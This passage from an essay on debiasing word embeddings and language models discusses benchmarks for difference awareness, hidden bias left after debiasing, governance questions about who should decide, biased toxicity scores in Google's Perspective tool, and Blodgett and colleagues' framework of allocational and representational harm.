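They wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer treats the groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. If $A$ is the number of correct answers in the first half, and $W$ is the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second, the two scores are

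$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always finds the right group in the first half but also singles out a group every time in the second scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95, where 1 is ideal, on two popular fairness tests that reward identical treatment, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

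Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four different prompts against bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said after the prompt that neither gender was. The declines were larger on the normative questions, but those are harder to interpret, because an answer that calls two assumptions equally harmful departs from the researchers' values and is not a factual error like a wrong employment figure.

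These results support the critics of debiasing by confirming that a system can need information about group differences to be fair. But they show that leaving the representations intact is not enough. Wang and colleagues changed only the prompts, so the models still had the information but failed to use it. The rules for behaviour also have to specify when a difference matters, which a general instruction to be unbiased does not do. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

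The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and half of them are specific to the United States, so they may not predict how models behave in other uses. The experiment also included no edited embeddings.

### Hidden bias and false assurance

The draft's warning about proxies was accurate. Gonen and Goldberg later found that hard debiasing left most of the old groupings of words in place. A company that relied on the improved scores could believe it had solved the problem when debiasing had only made it harder to measure.

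An incomplete edit can give false assurance that the bias is gone, even if it leaves the model's abilities untouched. Removing every trace of gender would answer this objection, but the most thorough methods also tend to remove more of the information a model needs.

Correcting a model's behaviour can mislead people in the same way. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, models that seemed fair in simple tests favoured some groups once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Hidden bias is a reason to test the finished system under realistic conditions, whichever debiasing method its makers used.

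### Who should decide, and where?

In a July blog post, Bryson (2016) pointed out that language usually changes through fashion and necessity, and sometimes through editors, academics or official bodies such as the Académie française. Bryson worried mainly that debiased systems could give technology companies a similar power over language without most people noticing. Bryson preferred to use AI to measure a culture's biases, so that people could decide for themselves what to change.

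This concern would remain even if editing the vectors did not reduce model quality, and it might grow, because companies would have less reason to avoid it. But leaving the vectors alone is also a choice, since it spreads the norms of whoever wrote the training text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also warned that engineers often stop a system from learning once it is in use, so it can perpetuate old biases for a long time without anyone re-examining them.

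Transparency is an argument for explicit rules, but not for every method that acts on behaviour. Bryson told the University of Bath in 2017 that explicit programming would let everyone see and understand the rules an AI system follows. This is true of a written rule or a translation menu with two options, but much less true of preference training, which adjusts millions of weights that nobody can read.

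The critics' argument that the remedy should fit the task is their most durable, because it would hold even if editing methods improved. A university can decide how far fairness should outweigh predicted grades in admissions, and a hospital can decide differently about diagnoses. The publisher of a set of word vectors can't make either decision, because people will use the vectors for both purposes and many others.

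### What if nobody adds a safeguard?

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They reply to the argument that society needs debiasing more than word vectors do by saying that computer systems should at least not amplify society's biases. They accept that a biased embedding might contain statistics useful for particular applications, and that engineers could then use the original. Otherwise, they recommend that people "err on the side of neutrality".

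The two sides therefore disagree partly about the default. Schmidt thought the right place to debias vectors might well be where people use them, but that in most cases no one would do it. He also doubted that engineers would consult ethicists first, and thought that telling them to would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. This is a strong reply for vectors that anyone can download and put into a product, but a weaker one for today's chatbots, whose makers control the finished system and already train its behaviour. Publishers of downloadable vectors could offer both edited and unedited versions and make the edited one the default, so that anyone who wanted the stereotypes would have to choose them.

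Google's Perspective tool, which detects abusive comments, suggests what can happen without a safeguard. *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a blog post from the language-technology project ConceptNet, reports that the tool rated "Hello, my name is Emily" as 4% likely to seem toxic, but 21% with "Shaniqua" in place of "Emily". A suggestion to get Italian food scored 9%, and the same suggestion about Mexican food scored 29%. The post blames associations in word vectors. The scores alone can't confirm that, because biased labels in the training data could have the same effect, but Google evidently released the tool without correcting the problem.

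In some systems there is also no separate decision to correct, because the similarity between vectors directly determines the output. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. In the Google News vectors, computing terms are closer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine that used these vectors could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

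Hard debiasing would fix this example if "Mary" and "John" were one of its equalised pairs. Engineers could also fix it without editing the vectors by making the search engine ignore first names, but then users couldn't search for Mary by her first name. The case for editing is strongest in systems like this one, which rank results directly by the vectors and have no trained layers that depend on the original values.

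### Asking who is harmed

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticise researchers for choosing a method before saying what is wrong. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and found that many never explain which behaviour is harmful, how, or to whom. Daumé, who had questioned the phrase "bias is meaning", co-wrote the paper.

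Blodgett and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly. It causes representational harm when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers working on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by later effects that they imagined but did not measure, such as unfair sorting of CVs. One of the examples Blodgett and colleagues quote comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

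Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harm matters in its own right. A search engine that shows stereotyped results, or a chatbot that describes every nurse as a woman, does harm even if nobody loses a job because of it. This strengthens the case for acting early, because such harm may never involve a formal decision that someone could review.

A stereotyped vector is not necessarily harmful in itself. Blodgett and colleagues are concerned with how systems behave, and a vector affects people only through a system's outputs. An engineer who wants to edit an embedding should therefore be able to name the output that will change and the people who will benefit. So should an engineer who leaves the embedding alone and promises to correct the system's decisions later. Blodgett and colleagues would put both plans to the affected communities and let them ask whether the system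 should be built at all.
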